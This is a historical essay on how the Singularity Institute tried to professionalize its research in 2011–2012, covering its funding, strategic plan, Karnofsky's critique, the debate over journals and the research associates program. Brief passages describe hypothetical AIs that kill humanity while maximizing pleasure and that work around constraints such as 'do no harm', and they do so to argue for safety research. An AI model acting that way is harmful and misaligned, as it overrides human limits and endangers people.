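# Professionalizing the Singularity Institute's research under Luke Muehlhauser, 2011–2012

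## The Singularity Institute in 2011 and the complaint about its research

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) was a small charity in the San Francisco Bay Area that worked on the risks of machines smarter than people. According to its *Strategic Plan* (2011), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013, and many of its older web pages now carry the later name. By 2011 the institute had a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, that drew about 1,000 people. It also had wealthy backers and a busy discussion site, Less Wrong, which Yudkowsky had started for studying clear thinking. But it had comparatively little research that outside scientists could check, and critics and some supporters were saying so. The institute tried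 to answer them in 2011 and 2012, mostly under a new executive director, Luke Muehlhauser.

The institute originally intended to build a smarter-than-human machine itself. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, which draws on the charity's tax forms, gives the institute's purpose from 2000 to 2006 as creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The 2011 plan has the broader mission of ensuring that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society, whoever creates it.

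### Friendly AI and the intelligence explosion

The institute's case rested on an argument that the statistician I. J. Good made in 1965. Good proposed that, past some threshold, an AI would be clever enough to improve its own design, and the improved AI would find further improvements, until it far exceeded human ability. He called this an intelligence explosion. MIRI's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an introduction from about 2010, gives no date for it and concedes that its speed is hard to estimate, because every gain makes the AI a better researcher but the easy gains run out. The institute expected the first effect to outweigh the second for a good while. If software was the main obstacle, there might be plenty of cheap hardware to run many fast copies of the right program by the time somebody wrote it.

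Such a machine could be dangerous without hating anyone, because human survival takes resources that an AI might use for other purposes. In an interview that MIRI (2011) published that September, Muehlhauser gave the example of an AI programmed to maximize pleasure. It might follow its programming exactly and still turn most of the Earth into computers, killing everyone in the process, and then fill the solar system with tiny digital minds that repeat one blissful experience forever. Muehlhauser also did not think that rules like "do no harm" would hold, since an AI with conflicting goals would eventually find a way around them.

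The institute's answer was Friendly AI, meaning an AI with benevolent motivations that stay stable while it improves itself. The 2010 introduction illustrates this stability with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people because he does not want people to die. An AI that already cares about people should likewise refuse to rewrite itself into one that does not. The argument requires the AI to foresee correctly what each change to its own code will do, perhaps through a million changes in a row, and nobody knew how to guarantee that. A second problem was what the AI should care about. Human values are complicated and people cannot identify them by introspection alone, so the institute expected that an AI would have to learn them by studying people. It would also have to allow for moral progress, since a machine with the fixed values of 1800 might now be fighting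 to bring back slavery.

When an interviewer asked why the institute had produced no AI code, Muehlhauser explained that most of the open problems in this area were in mathematics and philosophy. That is a fair explanation, but it meant that people could judge the institute only by its writing.

### What counts as a publication

Academics give a piece of writing more or less weight depending on how it was published. Journal articles count for the most in most fields. Specialists chosen by the journal's editor have usually reviewed them, often with a round or two of revision. Conference papers get a quicker review, and their weight depends heavily on the conference. In computer science, the top meetings rank with good journals, while a paper at a small workshop may do little for its author's reputation. Book chapters are often invited by the volume's editors, and the checking varies from strict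 to nominal. An organization publishes a working paper itself, without outside review, so even if the paper is excellent, someone who doesn't know the organization can only learn that by reading it.

Most of the institute's output before 2011 was in lighter formats than the journal article. Yudkowsky's best-known overview of AI risk was a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008). Carl Shulman's "Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions" was a paper for a European conference on computing and philosophy in 2009. In late 2010 the institute published Yudkowsky's long paper on decision theory, the study of how to choose well. In a March 2011 Less Wrong post, *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals*, Muehlhauser wrote that the institute had no papers in established peer-reviewed journals, and warned that many donors knew the difference between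 a journal and a conference.

### Staff and money at the start of 2011

Much of what outsiders know about how the institute worked at this time comes from notes that Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, posted at the end of April 2011. He had interviewed Jasen Murray and others at the institute that February. The institute paid salaries to four full-time employees: Yudkowsky ($80,000 a year); the president, Michael Vassar ($60,000); the chief operating officer, Amy Willey ($50,000); and Anna Salamon ($36,000), who did research and outreach to academics. Murray ran a program of visiting fellows, who came for a few months at a time and worked on anything from models of friendliness to why astronomers see no other civilizations. Most fellows got only room and board. Murray and two researchers, Peter de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk, also got $1,500 a month.

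The staff put total spending at roughly $500,000 a year. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a digest of the charity's tax filings, lists more than that for 2010, with expenses of $644,669. The Summit probably accounts for the difference. The staff described it as slightly profitable and may have left it out of their figure. Subtracting the $158,891 that the institute earned from its programs that year leaves about $486,000 in spending.

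The institute's money came from a few people. The staff said the investor Peter Thiel had given $250,000 over the previous year, out of a total income for the institute that they guessed at $500,000 to $700,000. The filing for 2010 lists $914,898. *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), a review of the tax forms by a Less Wrong reader with no tie to the institute, also noted the reliance on large donors, along with a theft of $118,803 in 2009 and reserves too small to cover a year's work. The reader still wanted to donate after finishing the review.

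### The complaint

Karnofsky told the staff that he agreed with many of their most controversial views, including that an unfriendly AI could threaten human existence and that a Friendly one would be enormously good. But he doubted the team. He saw few achievements that he would call "impressive", by which he meant things that many people have tried to do and few have managed. His examples were patents, publications, and inventions that sell. The institute's publications were in philosophy, and he questioned their relevance.

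Karnofsky reasoned that nobody could yet test whether the institute's work would make AI safe, so a donor had to ask instead whether its people had rare insight and ability. If they did, they should be able to turn some of it into results that others could recognize. Trying would also hold them to a standard other than their own intuitions. He added that the people best placed to judge the institute's arguments seemed mostly to ignore them, so the lack of a good rebuttal proved little. The staff pointed to two impressive supporters, Thiel and Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had gone around the Bay Area looking for somebody with a strong counterargument and had found none. Karnofsky said that a talk with Tallinn might change his mind. When they talked that spring, Karnofsky was still asking whether "this team, at this time" could build the tools that Tallinn hoped for (GiveWell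 2011).

A common defense of the institute, which some of its admirers had made to Karnofsky, was that even a minute chance of saving the world justified a donation. He rejected this argument, calling it Pascal's Mugging after a thought experiment in which a stranger extracts money by promising an enormous but extremely improbable reward. The staff said they rejected it too, so it played no part in the dispute, and they had to show that they were competent instead.

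The two sides disagreed about patents and products. The staff feared that publishing anything generally useful for building advanced AI would help someone build an unsafe one first. Karnofsky thought that a group with real insight could find harmless outlets, such as speech recognition or translation software. The staff's worry has some force for products of that kind, which do advance AI in general, but much less for papers on why an AI might be dangerous or how to think about its goals. The staff did not resist publishing such papers at all. They said they were already pushing to get into traditional academic journals, as one of the challenges they had set themselves.

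They also said they had so little to show because they had changed paths a lot. Their example was Flare, a programming language that Yudkowsky had been creating and then dropped after deciding it was the wrong problem. This is a weak excuse, because Timelines dates the end of Flare to 2003, eight years before the interview. A more recent cause is easier to see in the staff's own list of who was doing what. Yudkowsky, the best-paid researcher, was writing two books on rationality, and Vassar was planning a panel of experts to sort out the scientific literature on subjects such as diet. The rationality work did not produce papers on AI, but it helped raise money. Muehlhauser later estimated that Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter* fan fiction, written to teach clear thinking, had brought in a fifth or a quarter of the money from the institute's 2011 summer fundraiser.

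It is unclear how far Murray spoke for the institute, since he ran the fellows program and was not one of the institute's leaders. But Willey saw the notes and sent corrections before GiveWell posted them. In the comments on the Less Wrong post *GiveWell.org interviews SIAI*, one reader thought the interviewee had been unprepared. Another defended the lack of a spending plan, arguing that the institute needed cash in hand for when the right person turned up. A third was surprised that nobody had discussed Karnofsky's main point, that even someone who accepted all of the institute's premises could see nothing very impressive in its work. This reader summed up Murray's reply as "we're working on it."

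### A push already under way

They had already been working on it for more than a year. In December 2009 the institute opened a fundraiser for its 2010 activities, with sponsors matching gifts up to $100,000, as described in MIRI's *Announcing the 2010 Singularity Research Challenge* (2009). Donors could choose particular proposals to fund, including some for academic papers, and anyone who gave $1,000 or more could approach Salamon about a new topic. The blog post *SIAI Matching Challenge* (2009) urged utilitarians to take up the offer and suggested a paper on which kinds of suffering in computer programs people should care about. The institute's introduction, from about 2010, invited outside researchers to join as coauthors, explaining that such a small group could start research programs but not carry them out alone.

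By February 2011 Salamon and Shulman were looking for academic venues that might publish the institute's ideas, with the stated aim of raising its prestige. De Blanc and Rayhawk were preparing work for that summer's conference on artificial general intelligence. So the institute had decided to publish more before Muehlhauser had any post there, but it had nobody to run the effort as a program.

### Muehlhauser's appointment

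Muehlhauser had studied psychology at university, found that he learned better alone, and become known for a philosophy blog and podcast and then for his many well-liked articles on Less Wrong. In the March 2011 post in which he told the institute how to publish in philosophy journals, he admitted that he had never done so himself. He did not yet work there, but he mentioned in the comments that the visiting fellows program had already accepted him and that he had quit his job in IT. In April he moved to the Bay Area and began as an unpaid visiting fellow. Over the summer he taught at the institute's rationality camps and led the writing of its first strategic plan, which took him more than a hundred hours. The board hired him as a research fellow on September 1 and made him executive director in November.

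That December, Muehlhauser took questions from Less Wrong readers in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, and one reader asked whether having a former intern in charge would look bad. He was not worried. He said the institute did not expect people to work their way up, and put them wherever they could do the most good. That answer may have pleased donors who knew him from Less Wrong, but it was unlikely to impress a university department. Still, he was more willing than Murray had been to grant that critics had a point. When Karnofsky (2012) published a longer assessment, Muehlhauser agreed in particular with its complaints about the institute's past competence.

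There were other staff changes in the same months. Murray resigned at the end of the summer to start a business. Louie Helm, the former visiting fellow who had persuaded Muehlhauser to apply, became director of development, in charge of fundraising and recruitment, on the same day that Muehlhauser became a research fellow. Shulman, who had already written several papers as a volunteer, had joined the paid staff shortly before. He worked closely with the Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's research group at Oxford. Vassar left the payroll to start a personalized medicine company but kept the title of president.

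In September the institute had eight full-time staff, who cost $368,000 a year, an average of $46,000 each. Four of them, Yudkowsky, Salamon, Shulman and Muehlhauser, were research fellows. The summer fundraiser had just brought in $250,000 with no gift above $25,000, a broader base than the one that had worried the reviewer of the tax forms. The institute still ran a small deficit in 2011, with revenue of $946,356 and expenses of $955,744, according to ProPublica. Contributions fell from about $756,000 in 2010 to $664,000, while program income rose to $282,000. Net assets at the end of December were $430,443, enough for five to six months at that rate of spending.

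Muehlhauser's promotion had taken one of the four research fellows away from research, and Yudkowsky did not plan to return to AI full-time until a separate organization had taken over the rationality training. In December, Muehlhauser told his viewers that 30 to 40 papers were "just waiting to be written". He said the thinking was done but was scattered across blog posts, emails and the heads of the staff. He had too few people to write the papers, and he gave out his email address for anyone who could help write them.

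## The August 2011 strategic plan and the question of journals

The Singularity Institute had operated for eleven years without a strategic plan when Muehlhauser began writing one in 2011. He spent a hundred-odd hours working on it with everyone on the staff. After the board approved the plan, the institute released it on August 26 and asked supporters for comments. One supporter, who had been disappointed by GiveWell's notes and had not planned to donate again that season, gave another $500 after reading it.

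### What the institute planned

The plan has three core strategies: solve open research problems in Friendly AI, bring in more people and money, and make the organization work better. For research, the staff wanted to write down the open problems and find people who could solve them, at universities and at contests such as the Math Olympiad. They also wanted to estimate the size of the risk from AI, partly by modeling the routes to an intelligence explosion. The organizational part was mostly routine administration, much of it taken from the guidelines of Charity Navigator, which rates charities. The institute would get five independent board members, publish audited accounts, adopt the usual policies on conflicts of interest and whistleblowing, and have its employees keep work logs.

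The plan lists academic papers under its second strategy, beside the Summit, the website and the volunteer program. Their purpose was to spread the institute's message and clarify its arguments. Muehlhauser and his colleagues saw papers mainly as a way to reach people and expected to solve the research problems by other means, which explains much of what he later wrote about journals.

The institute also ranked four priorities for 2011–2012. "Public-facing research" came first, followed by outreach and fundraising, a more effective organization, and the Summit. The institute said it put research first because published work would advance its mission directly and make it more credible, which would help it raise money and work with talented people.

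How far the institute would expand depended on donations. If donations held steady (Level One), the institute would invite four to eight more research associates, redesign its website and enlarge the volunteer program, and Yudkowsky would finish his rationality books and return to Friendly AI. If yearly fundraising rose by $500,000 and stayed there (Level Two), the institute would also hire two more full-time researchers, offer large prizes for solving important problems, run workshops, host professors on sabbatical, and hold a two-week summer program for young people who had done very well in mathematics or computing contests. An extra $500,000 was a lot to hope for, since it was more than half of the institute's 2011 revenue.

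### What became of the research promises

In April 2013 MIRI (2013) judged that it had "largely accomplished" the plan's short-term goals. It had less success with its research promises than that suggests.

More associates were the cheapest thing to promise, because they drew no salary. By December 2011, one associate, Daniel Dewey, had designed a new template for the institute's papers, and associates had contributed to unpublished research and to a Less Wrong post on decision theory.

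There is less evidence that the institute gained two more full-time researchers. Muehlhauser was on the research staff only until he became director. By December, Yudkowsky and Salamon were spending much of their time on the future rationality organization. Instead of adding salaried researchers, the institute paid remote researchers to do much of the work on its papers. This produced papers, but the plan had called for people who could solve open problems.

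The institute seems not to have followed through on the prizes. Muehlhauser mentioned none in his report on December 2011 or in his long list of improvements the following May. As soon as the plan appeared, a Less Wrong reader had argued that mathematically minded people care less about cash than about an interesting problem, and that the hard part is stating the problem precisely enough for someone to attack it. The reader said the institute should do that first, without waiting for another half million dollars. Muehlhauser agreed and replied that he was already working on it with Yudkowsky and others.

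Muehlhauser produced a list of open problems that winter, with references, and said it took him 16 hours. The institute's open problems at the time included how an AI should make decisions when it can rewrite the code it uses to decide, and how it can keep the same goals when its understanding of the world changes. For example, an AI with a goal defined in terms of atoms would have to translate that goal if it came to believe that atoms were not fundamental. These are real questions, but they had not yet been stated mathematically. When a reader asked Muehlhauser what the institute would give somebody like the mathematician Terence Tao to work on, he offered five such questions and added that the institute still had to write them up in full technical detail.

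The workshops took place, but late. In *Greetings from The Executive Director*, Muehlhauser (2013) told supporters in April 2013 that the second research workshop was in progress. By then the institute had relaunched itself as a center for mathematical research and given up two of the activities that had competed with research in 2011. The rationality training had become a separate organization, the Center for Applied Rationality, and Singularity University had acquired the Summit. The web page for MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011) now carries a note that the plan is obsolete.

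### Karnofsky's objection to the plan

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky welcomed the plan and the monthly updates that followed as gains in transparency. But he found "no clear metrics or goals" that the institute was committing to meet, apart from very basic tasks, such as designing a new website, and vague goals, such as publishing more papers.

He was right about the plan. Its few numerical targets are for recruitment and fundraising. For public-facing research, the top priority, it sets no number of papers, type of venue or deadline, so the institute could have counted either a single workshop paper or ten journal articles as success. This is odd, because in the same document the institute promised to give all its employees goals with deadlines.

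The monthly reports were Muehlhauser's answer to a different complaint. Supporters kept telling him they had no idea what the institute was doing, and he thought they had good reason. The first was MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, December 2011* (2012). It described an overview of the intelligence explosion that Muehlhauser and Salamon were working on. Shulman was writing with Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute on arms races, and with Bostrom on what we can learn from evolution about the difficulty of building AI. The winter fundraiser had raised more than $40,000 and had $60,000 to go. A long-time donor from outside the staff was training as treasurer, and Google had increased the free advertising it gave the institute from $10,000 to $40,000 a month.

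This is much more than outsiders could find out a year earlier. But the entries on papers record only that somebody "continued" to work on them, so a donor can't tell whether a paper is late. The report also has a long list of unpublished research, on subjects from nuclear extinction risks to brain-computer interfaces, with the explanation that most research takes one to three years to become a paper, if it ever does. That may well be true of research institutes in general, but it was little help to someone like Karnofsky, who wanted results he could judge.

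### The list of May 2012

Muehlhauser answered Karnofsky at more length in a comment under Karnofsky's post. He listed eighteen contrasts between the institute before September 2011, when he and Helm joined the staff, and the institute in May 2012. He wrote that the institute had previously had "very few" peer-reviewed publications but would have more for 2012 than for all past years combined, counting those still to come. Staff, who had kept no work logs, now all shared theirs with him, and he shared his with them and the board. He kept spreadsheets of the costs of big projects, which the institute had barely tracked in detail before. The donor database, once missing or badly broken, was now comprehensive. Three or four people regularly checked the bank accounts, which the institute had consolidated after the theft.

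A few of the changes directly affected research. The staff used to export papers straight from a word processor, sometimes without the authors' names. Now they were converting every paper to a standard layout, checking all the references and storing them in one central file. Muehlhauser had also compiled a bibliography of AI risk for 2012, an annotated list of journals that might take papers on the subject, and a list of articles he wanted somebody to write. Each had taken him 10 to 25 hours.

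Muehlhauser thought the institute was improving fast and had finally reached a "basic" level of organization. When Yudkowsky remarked that the improvements could not have happened without more funding than in earlier years, Muehlhauser publicly disagreed. He pointed out that most of the changes had cost very little and that many came straight out of *Nonprofits for Dummies*. When he became director and telephoned the institute's advisors, most of them told him that nobody there had ever asked them for advice before. He had felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate when he arrived in April 2011, but he no longer did. Yudkowsky said he had known he could not run the organization himself, and that the money had kept it running until it found someone who could.

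A reader of this exchange asked how likely it was that the staff, if they had ignored the standard books on running a charity, had also ignored the basics when they disagreed with mainstream AI researchers. This was the most important question for the institute's research, and work logs could not settle it.

The list only partly answers Karnofsky. It is good evidence that the new managers were competent and candid, which he had already been inclined to believe. But Muehlhauser was comparing the institute with its own past, using measures he chose afterwards, and he still set no target that he could fail to meet. Some of the plan's administrative work was also unfinished. In July, in the discussion of Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a reader warned that a friend in accounting would never give to a charity without audited accounts. Muehlhauser answered that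 he was still interviewing bookkeepers, who would have to put the books in order before anyone could audit them. He added that finding an accounting firm to do the audit for free was "somewhere around #27" on his list of urgent tasks.

The nearest thing to a proper test of the plan came in MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), where Muehlhauser reported on each of the August 2011 priorities. For public-facing research, he again gave the comparison with all past years combined, and admitted that some publications due in 2012 had slipped to 2013. A count of peer-reviewed publications thus became the measure of success that the plan had lacked. This was a surprising choice, because he had spent much of 2011 arguing that such publications were often not worth the trouble.

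### The case for journals in March 2011

Muehlhauser had initially favored journals. In March 2011, after reading most of the literature on machine ethics (the study of how to make machines behave morally), he concluded that the field had not caught up with where Yudkowsky had been in about 2001. He thought this was partly because the institute had never explained itself in the field's language or journals. He expected that doing so would win over some donors, make the institute look less like a cult, and save the staff from answering the same elementary questions. It might also get capable outsiders to work on Friendly AI. It would also attract criticism, some of it valid.

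To show what he meant by the field's language, Muehlhauser described how he would rewrite Yudkowsky's 2004 paper "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" for a journal. In the paper, Yudkowsky proposes, roughly, that a Friendly AI should try to do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, to the extent that their wishes would then agree.

Muehlhauser would begin by telling readers that the subject was how to design an AI's goals so that it behaves ethically. About two dozen works on this existed in 2004, under names such as "artificial morality" and "computational ethics". A journal article would cite them and use whichever name served best.

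The next term is "volition", which Yudkowsky introduces with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. You guess that the diamond is in box A and decide to take that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that your *decision* is to take A and your *volition* is to take B. Muehlhauser objected that philosophers already have words for this. You want the diamond as an end, and you want box A only as a means to it, because you are mistaken about where the diamond is. Your volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is close to what philosophers call a fully informed desire, meaning what you would want if you knew the relevant facts. The literature on such desires is large and precise, and a referee would expect the author to choose one version of the concept and cite the people who use it.

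The word "extrapolated" causes more serious trouble, because Yudkowsky uses it for two different things. One is the correction in the box example, where better information changes only your means, not your end. The other is the change he imagines in people who think faster or who "had grown up farther together". Their ends might change too, and a person who has grown up in other company may not care for diamonds at all.

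An AI that only corrected your means would give you box B, but one that also extrapolated your ends might keep both boxes from you, on the grounds that a better version of you would not want a diamond. It would then need an argument for why that better version's wishes should count. Philosophers had raised many objections to such theories, which they call idealized preference theories, and readers who knew these objections would expect the paper to answer them. Muehlhauser said in the comments that he did not know whether Yudkowsky's version overcame the standard problems. He had tried to read the paper several times and had given up in confusion, partly because of the ambiguity about means and ends.

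The remaining changes are small. A philosopher would replace Yudkowsky's "spread" with "uncertainty" and his "muddle" with "inconsistency" or "incoherence". His claim that human wishes are complicated would need citations to the neuroscience of pleasure and desire, which Muehlhauser thought overwhelmingly supported it.

Yudkowsky accepted that the paper needed rewriting but doubted that he should do it for philosophers. He wanted to reach the general public and competent AI researchers, and he worried about turning Friendly AI into a field where people gain prestige by writing papers that are hard to read. Muehlhauser replied that these researchers read journals such as *Minds and Machines* and *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, which expect the style he was describing. Judging by his own example, Muehlhauser had the stronger argument. Most of his changes would make the paper easier to read, and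 separating the two senses of "extrapolated" exposes a gap that the original wording obscures.

### Second thoughts

Once he was working among the staff that spring, Muehlhauser posted *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* (2011), which gave four reasons. Articles on websites, such as Yudkowsky's essays and Bostrom's preprints, seemed to have had more readers and influence than journal articles. Journal articles took a lot of time, money and expertise. Reviewers had biases, and journals disliked novelty. And it was easier to influence academics who already knew how to publish, as Shulman was doing, than to go through the process oneself. When someone asked whether he had only just learned these things or had come to find them more persuasive, he said it was both.

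The commenters had evidence for both sides. One had just read a doctoral dissertation from Rutgers, which had one of the world's top philosophy departments. The dissertation listed three works as inspirations: Mill's *On Liberty*, Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, and Yudkowsky's "Creating Friendly AI", which the institute had simply posted online in 2001. Even so, this commenter favored publishing in mainstream venues. Another, who knew peer review well, thought that responding to detailed criticism usually made a paper stronger. Peer review also lets readers outside a specialty know that someone has checked whether a paper describes rival views fairly and doesn't overclaim. A third brought up Grigori Perelman, who posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online instead of publishing it in a journal. The obvious reply was that very few papers posted online are like Perelman's.

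By his December 2011 video answers, Muehlhauser had hardened his position on journals. He now stressed the delay, which he put at four months to two years, and the dozens of hours that authors spend adjusting sentences after the important ideas are on paper. Academics put up with this because they need tenure, but the institute's staff did not need it. He thought journals could be "something of a lost purpose" for people trying to solve hard problems quickly. He wanted the institute to publish more research, mostly as blog posts and working papers, with some in journals when that took little time and effort.

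His model was the Polymath Project. In January 2009 the Cambridge mathematician and Fields medalist Timothy Gowers put a difficult unsolved problem on his blog and invited anyone to help. Over 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 comments and solved a harder problem than the one he had posed. Muehlhauser said that the institute had already done something similar, if more slowly, when Yudkowsky posted problems in decision theory on Less Wrong and readers worked on solutions.

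The example supports his point about speed, but it is a much weaker answer to the institute's critics. Gowers and Terence Tao, who also took part, already had the highest reputations in their field, and any competent mathematician could check the proof. The institute had no such reputation, and much of what it wanted to publish was philosophy and forecasting, where readers cannot check the conclusion line by line.

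The reader who prompted this answer had asked about rigor, not journals, and Muehlhauser at first misunderstood what the reader meant. The reader wanted a textbook on the mathematics of Friendly AI within 15 years, comparable to the standard works on causality and computation. Muehlhauser said he would love to see one too, as long as it did not explain how to build dangerous systems, and agreed that research would have to increase before anyone could write it.

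### The argument of June 2012

Six months later Muehlhauser was defending papers again. In June 2012 Alyssa Vance posted "Why Academic Papers Are A Terrible Discussion Forum" on Less Wrong, giving reasons that overlapped heavily with Muehlhauser's from the year before: papers take months or years to come out, most people outside universities can't get them, hardly anybody reads them, and academia rewards conformity. Vance added that papers rarely persuade anyone of a philosophical argument, and that neither the Less Wrong community nor its ideas had come out of academia.

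Muehlhauser answered the claims one at a time in *academic papers are a terrible way to discuss Friendly AI* (2012), a reply that took its title from one of them. He conceded the main point, agreeing that almost all discussion of Friendly AI took place in conversation, on mailing lists and on forums. The day before, he said, he had covered more ground in three hours with Yudkowsky, Salamon and the researcher Paul Christiano than he could have fitted into a 20-page paper. He added that nobody was waiting for papers to move the theory forward. On delay and access, he replied that the institute put preprints on its website as soon as it had written them, and that far more people read them there than in the journals.

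Vance then asked what the papers were for, if not for discussion. Muehlhauser gave five purposes:

- to catch the interest of able people whom cheaper methods miss, including busy ones who use peer review to decide what to read;
- to save the staff from explaining everything in person;
- to gain some credibility;
- to show that the institute could do serious research;
- to force its writers to be clear and to connect their claims to the existing literature.

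He noticed afterwards that he had not thought to include producing original research, and he declined to add it.

Vance and Muehlhauser disagreed most about whether this worked. Vance asked which busy people had ignored the institute for lack of peer review and then become useful to it. Muehlhauser was still gathering data and did not have permission to share most of it, but he named Nick Beckstead and Jason Matheny, who had become interested in existential risk through Bostrom's paper "Astronomical Waste". These cases show that a good academic paper can recruit people, but Bostrom was at Oxford, so they are weak evidence about papers from a charity in California. They also don't show whether Beckstead and Matheny would have passed over the same argument on a blog.

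Muehlhauser was more convincing about the time that journal publication would take. Vance had heard from a graduate student about a paper that took hundreds of hours of extra work over a full year. Muehlhauser pointed out that the student's career depended on satisfying an advisor or a particular journal, and that nobody at the institute was in that position. If a journal asked for 30 hours of changes that did not improve the paper, he would send it somewhere else. He expected that *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing magazine, might turn down an article he had written with Bostrom as too philosophical, and they would then try to publish it elsewhere. He had ignored some useless reviewers' comments on two of his book chapters, but the rest had made the chapters significantly better.

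Authors who move on whenever a journal asks for too much will tend to end up in less demanding ones, and another Less Wrong commenter doubted that papers there were worth having. Imagining being a referee for the institute's papers, this commenter would sometimes have refused to review one because the journal was not worth the time or the introduction was so off-putting. The commenter thought that a lot of "really low impact articles" would not help, and suggested trying the most prominent journals first, especially those that occasionally print something strange. Meanwhile, the institute could publish modest but unarguable results in specialist journals to convince people that its researchers were sane. In March 2011 Muehlhauser had advised the reverse, starting with established but less prestigious journals and working upward. His route is more realistic for authors with no record, but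 the objection still weakens the case for his favorite statistic, because a count of peer-reviewed publications gives an obscure venue the same weight as a famous one.

### Whether the positions fit together

As policy, Muehlhauser's positions on papers are mostly consistent. From April 2011 onward he held that thinking went faster in conversation and on blogs, but he also believed throughout that papers helped with people outside the institute's circle. Even in December 2011, at his most skeptical, he granted that prestige draws attention to neglected subjects. The August plan likewise treats papers as a means of attracting people and money.

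Muehlhauser's strongest argument against journals was that they used up researchers' time, but by May 2012 he had also found a way to spend much less of it. He had a dozen papers in development and expected remote researchers to do most of the work, leaving him only 5 to 20 percent of the total hours. Contractors could usefully do work that was not worth Yudkowsky's time.

It was inconsistent for Muehlhauser to treat the number of peer-reviewed publications as the main sign of research progress. If papers were meant to reach people, the institute should have measured whom they reached, and in June 2012 he could name only a couple of people. If the aim was to solve problems, the count missed that work, which by his own account happened elsewhere. The most likely reason for using the count is that it was easy to collect and critics such as Karnofsky had asked for something like it.

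In 2013, the institute's first mathematical result gave Muehlhauser a better example of fast, open research than he had in 2011. Within hours of the draft going online, Gowers and several other professional mathematicians had read it and commented. Muehlhauser was struck by how much faster mathematics got academic attention than philosophy or forecasting did. No journal had reviewed the draft, but mathematicians could check it themselves. Most readers could not check the institute's arguments about the future of AI, so peer review, though slow, was more useful for those papers.

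## The research associates program

The Singularity Institute began its research associates program between February and July 2011. In February, when Karnofsky asked the staff to lay out everything the institute was doing, they did not mention any associates. The institute opened a fundraiser on July 22, and its *Announcing the $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011) lists the program's launch among the institute's achievements since the start of 2010. The institute also said it would add more researchers over the coming year.

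Associates did research under the institute's name but drew no salary. The institute offered to help with expenses, such as travel to a conference to present a paper relevant to its mission. A supporter asked whether this was enough for associates to work full-time on research, and was told that the institute did not have the money for that. The institute liked the program because it could support some extra research with almost no increase in its budget. That December, according to *A brief summary of recent happenings at the Singularity Institute* (2011), the institute had almost enough money to get through 2012 if it hired no more researchers.

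### Who joined

The institute presented the program as an expansion of its research and named three associates that summer. Daniel Dewey worked on AI and Vladimir Nesov on decision theory. The third was Peter de Blanc, who was receiving a monthly stipend from the institute in February. At least nine more people had joined by the end of 2012.

| When the institute named them | Associates |
|---|---|
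| Summer 2011 | Daniel Dewey, Vladimir Nesov, Peter de Blanc |
| January 2012 | Paul Christiano, Tyrrell McAllister, János Kramár, Mihály Barasz |
| April 2012 | Kaj Sotala |
| By September 2012 | Joshua Fox |
| December 2012 | Benja Fallenstein, Marcello Herreshoff, Bill Hibbard |

The August 2011 plan called for four to eight more associates. The institute added eight, not counting Fox, whose starting date is uncertain.

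Several associates had careers or studies elsewhere. Barasz worked at Google in Switzerland, Fallenstein was a mathematics student in Vienna, and Hibbard was an emeritus scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. By the time of MIRI's *November 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Dewey was also a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute. Barasz was one of eight donors who put up $115,000 to match other people's gifts to the institute that winter.

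### How it differed from the Visiting Fellows program

The institute already had a program for outside researchers, the Visiting Fellows program, which Timelines dates to 2009. That year, Anna Salamon's *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* invited people to start with a quick email and offered them room, board and, if needed, airfare. Housing people in California made this program much more expensive. In February 2011 the staff told Karnofsky that it cost about $15,000 a month, including the stipends for Murray, de Blanc and Rayhawk. That would be $180,000 a year, more than a third of what they said the institute spent. They also said the program had almost paid for itself in donations.

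The fellows program that Karnofsky heard about was due to end in March 2011. The institute relaunched it in January 2012 on a much smaller scale, with only one or two fellows at a time, according to MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, January 2012* (2012). The first was Jake Nebel, a Princeton philosophy undergraduate, who was there for the last week of January.

Fellows lived near the staff for weeks or months, and some of them stayed. Muehlhauser and Helm both started as fellows, and in January 2013 MIRI credited the program with essentially creating its Bay Area community, along with staff members and supporters. An associate, by contrast, could stay in Vienna or Zurich and keep a job. Associates were a much cheaper way for the institute to add members to its research team, but the staff had less influence over their day-to-day work.

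### Yampolskiy and Fox on safety engineering

One of the associates' main publications outside the AGI conferences was "Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence", which Fox wrote with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. It appeared in the philosophy journal *Topoi*.

Yampolskiy and Fox begin by rejecting two popular ideas about intelligent machines. The first is to regard the machines as moral agents, with duties and perhaps rights. Yampolskiy and Fox think this is misguided for machines both below and above human level. Today's programs do not understand right and wrong, and superhuman ones need not have anything like a human conscience. They support the second point in a companion book chapter, whose abstract appears in *Three new papers on AI risk*, by arguing that human minds are only a tiny part of the range of possible minds.

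The other idea is to leave the machine's goals alone and constrain its behavior, for example with a list of forbidden acts. A clever enough AI would get around such constraints, as Muehlhauser had pointed out about rules like "do no harm".

Yampolskiy and Fox instead propose a new science of safety engineering. Its task would be to build systems that aim at what people value, and to prove that the systems will keep these values however often they improve themselves. They want a proof because testing the original program is not enough once it has rewritten itself into a different one.

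They also argue that AGI research is unethical unless careful safety design comes first, and they want review boards to oversee it. One reader of the preprint objected that regulation would hold back the researchers who obey it and let others reach the technology first, and asked who would make sure the regulators could be trusted. The objection to the boards is serious, since a board in one country cannot stop a laboratory in another. But it does not affect the argument for safety engineering, which would be just as necessary if nobody regulated the field.

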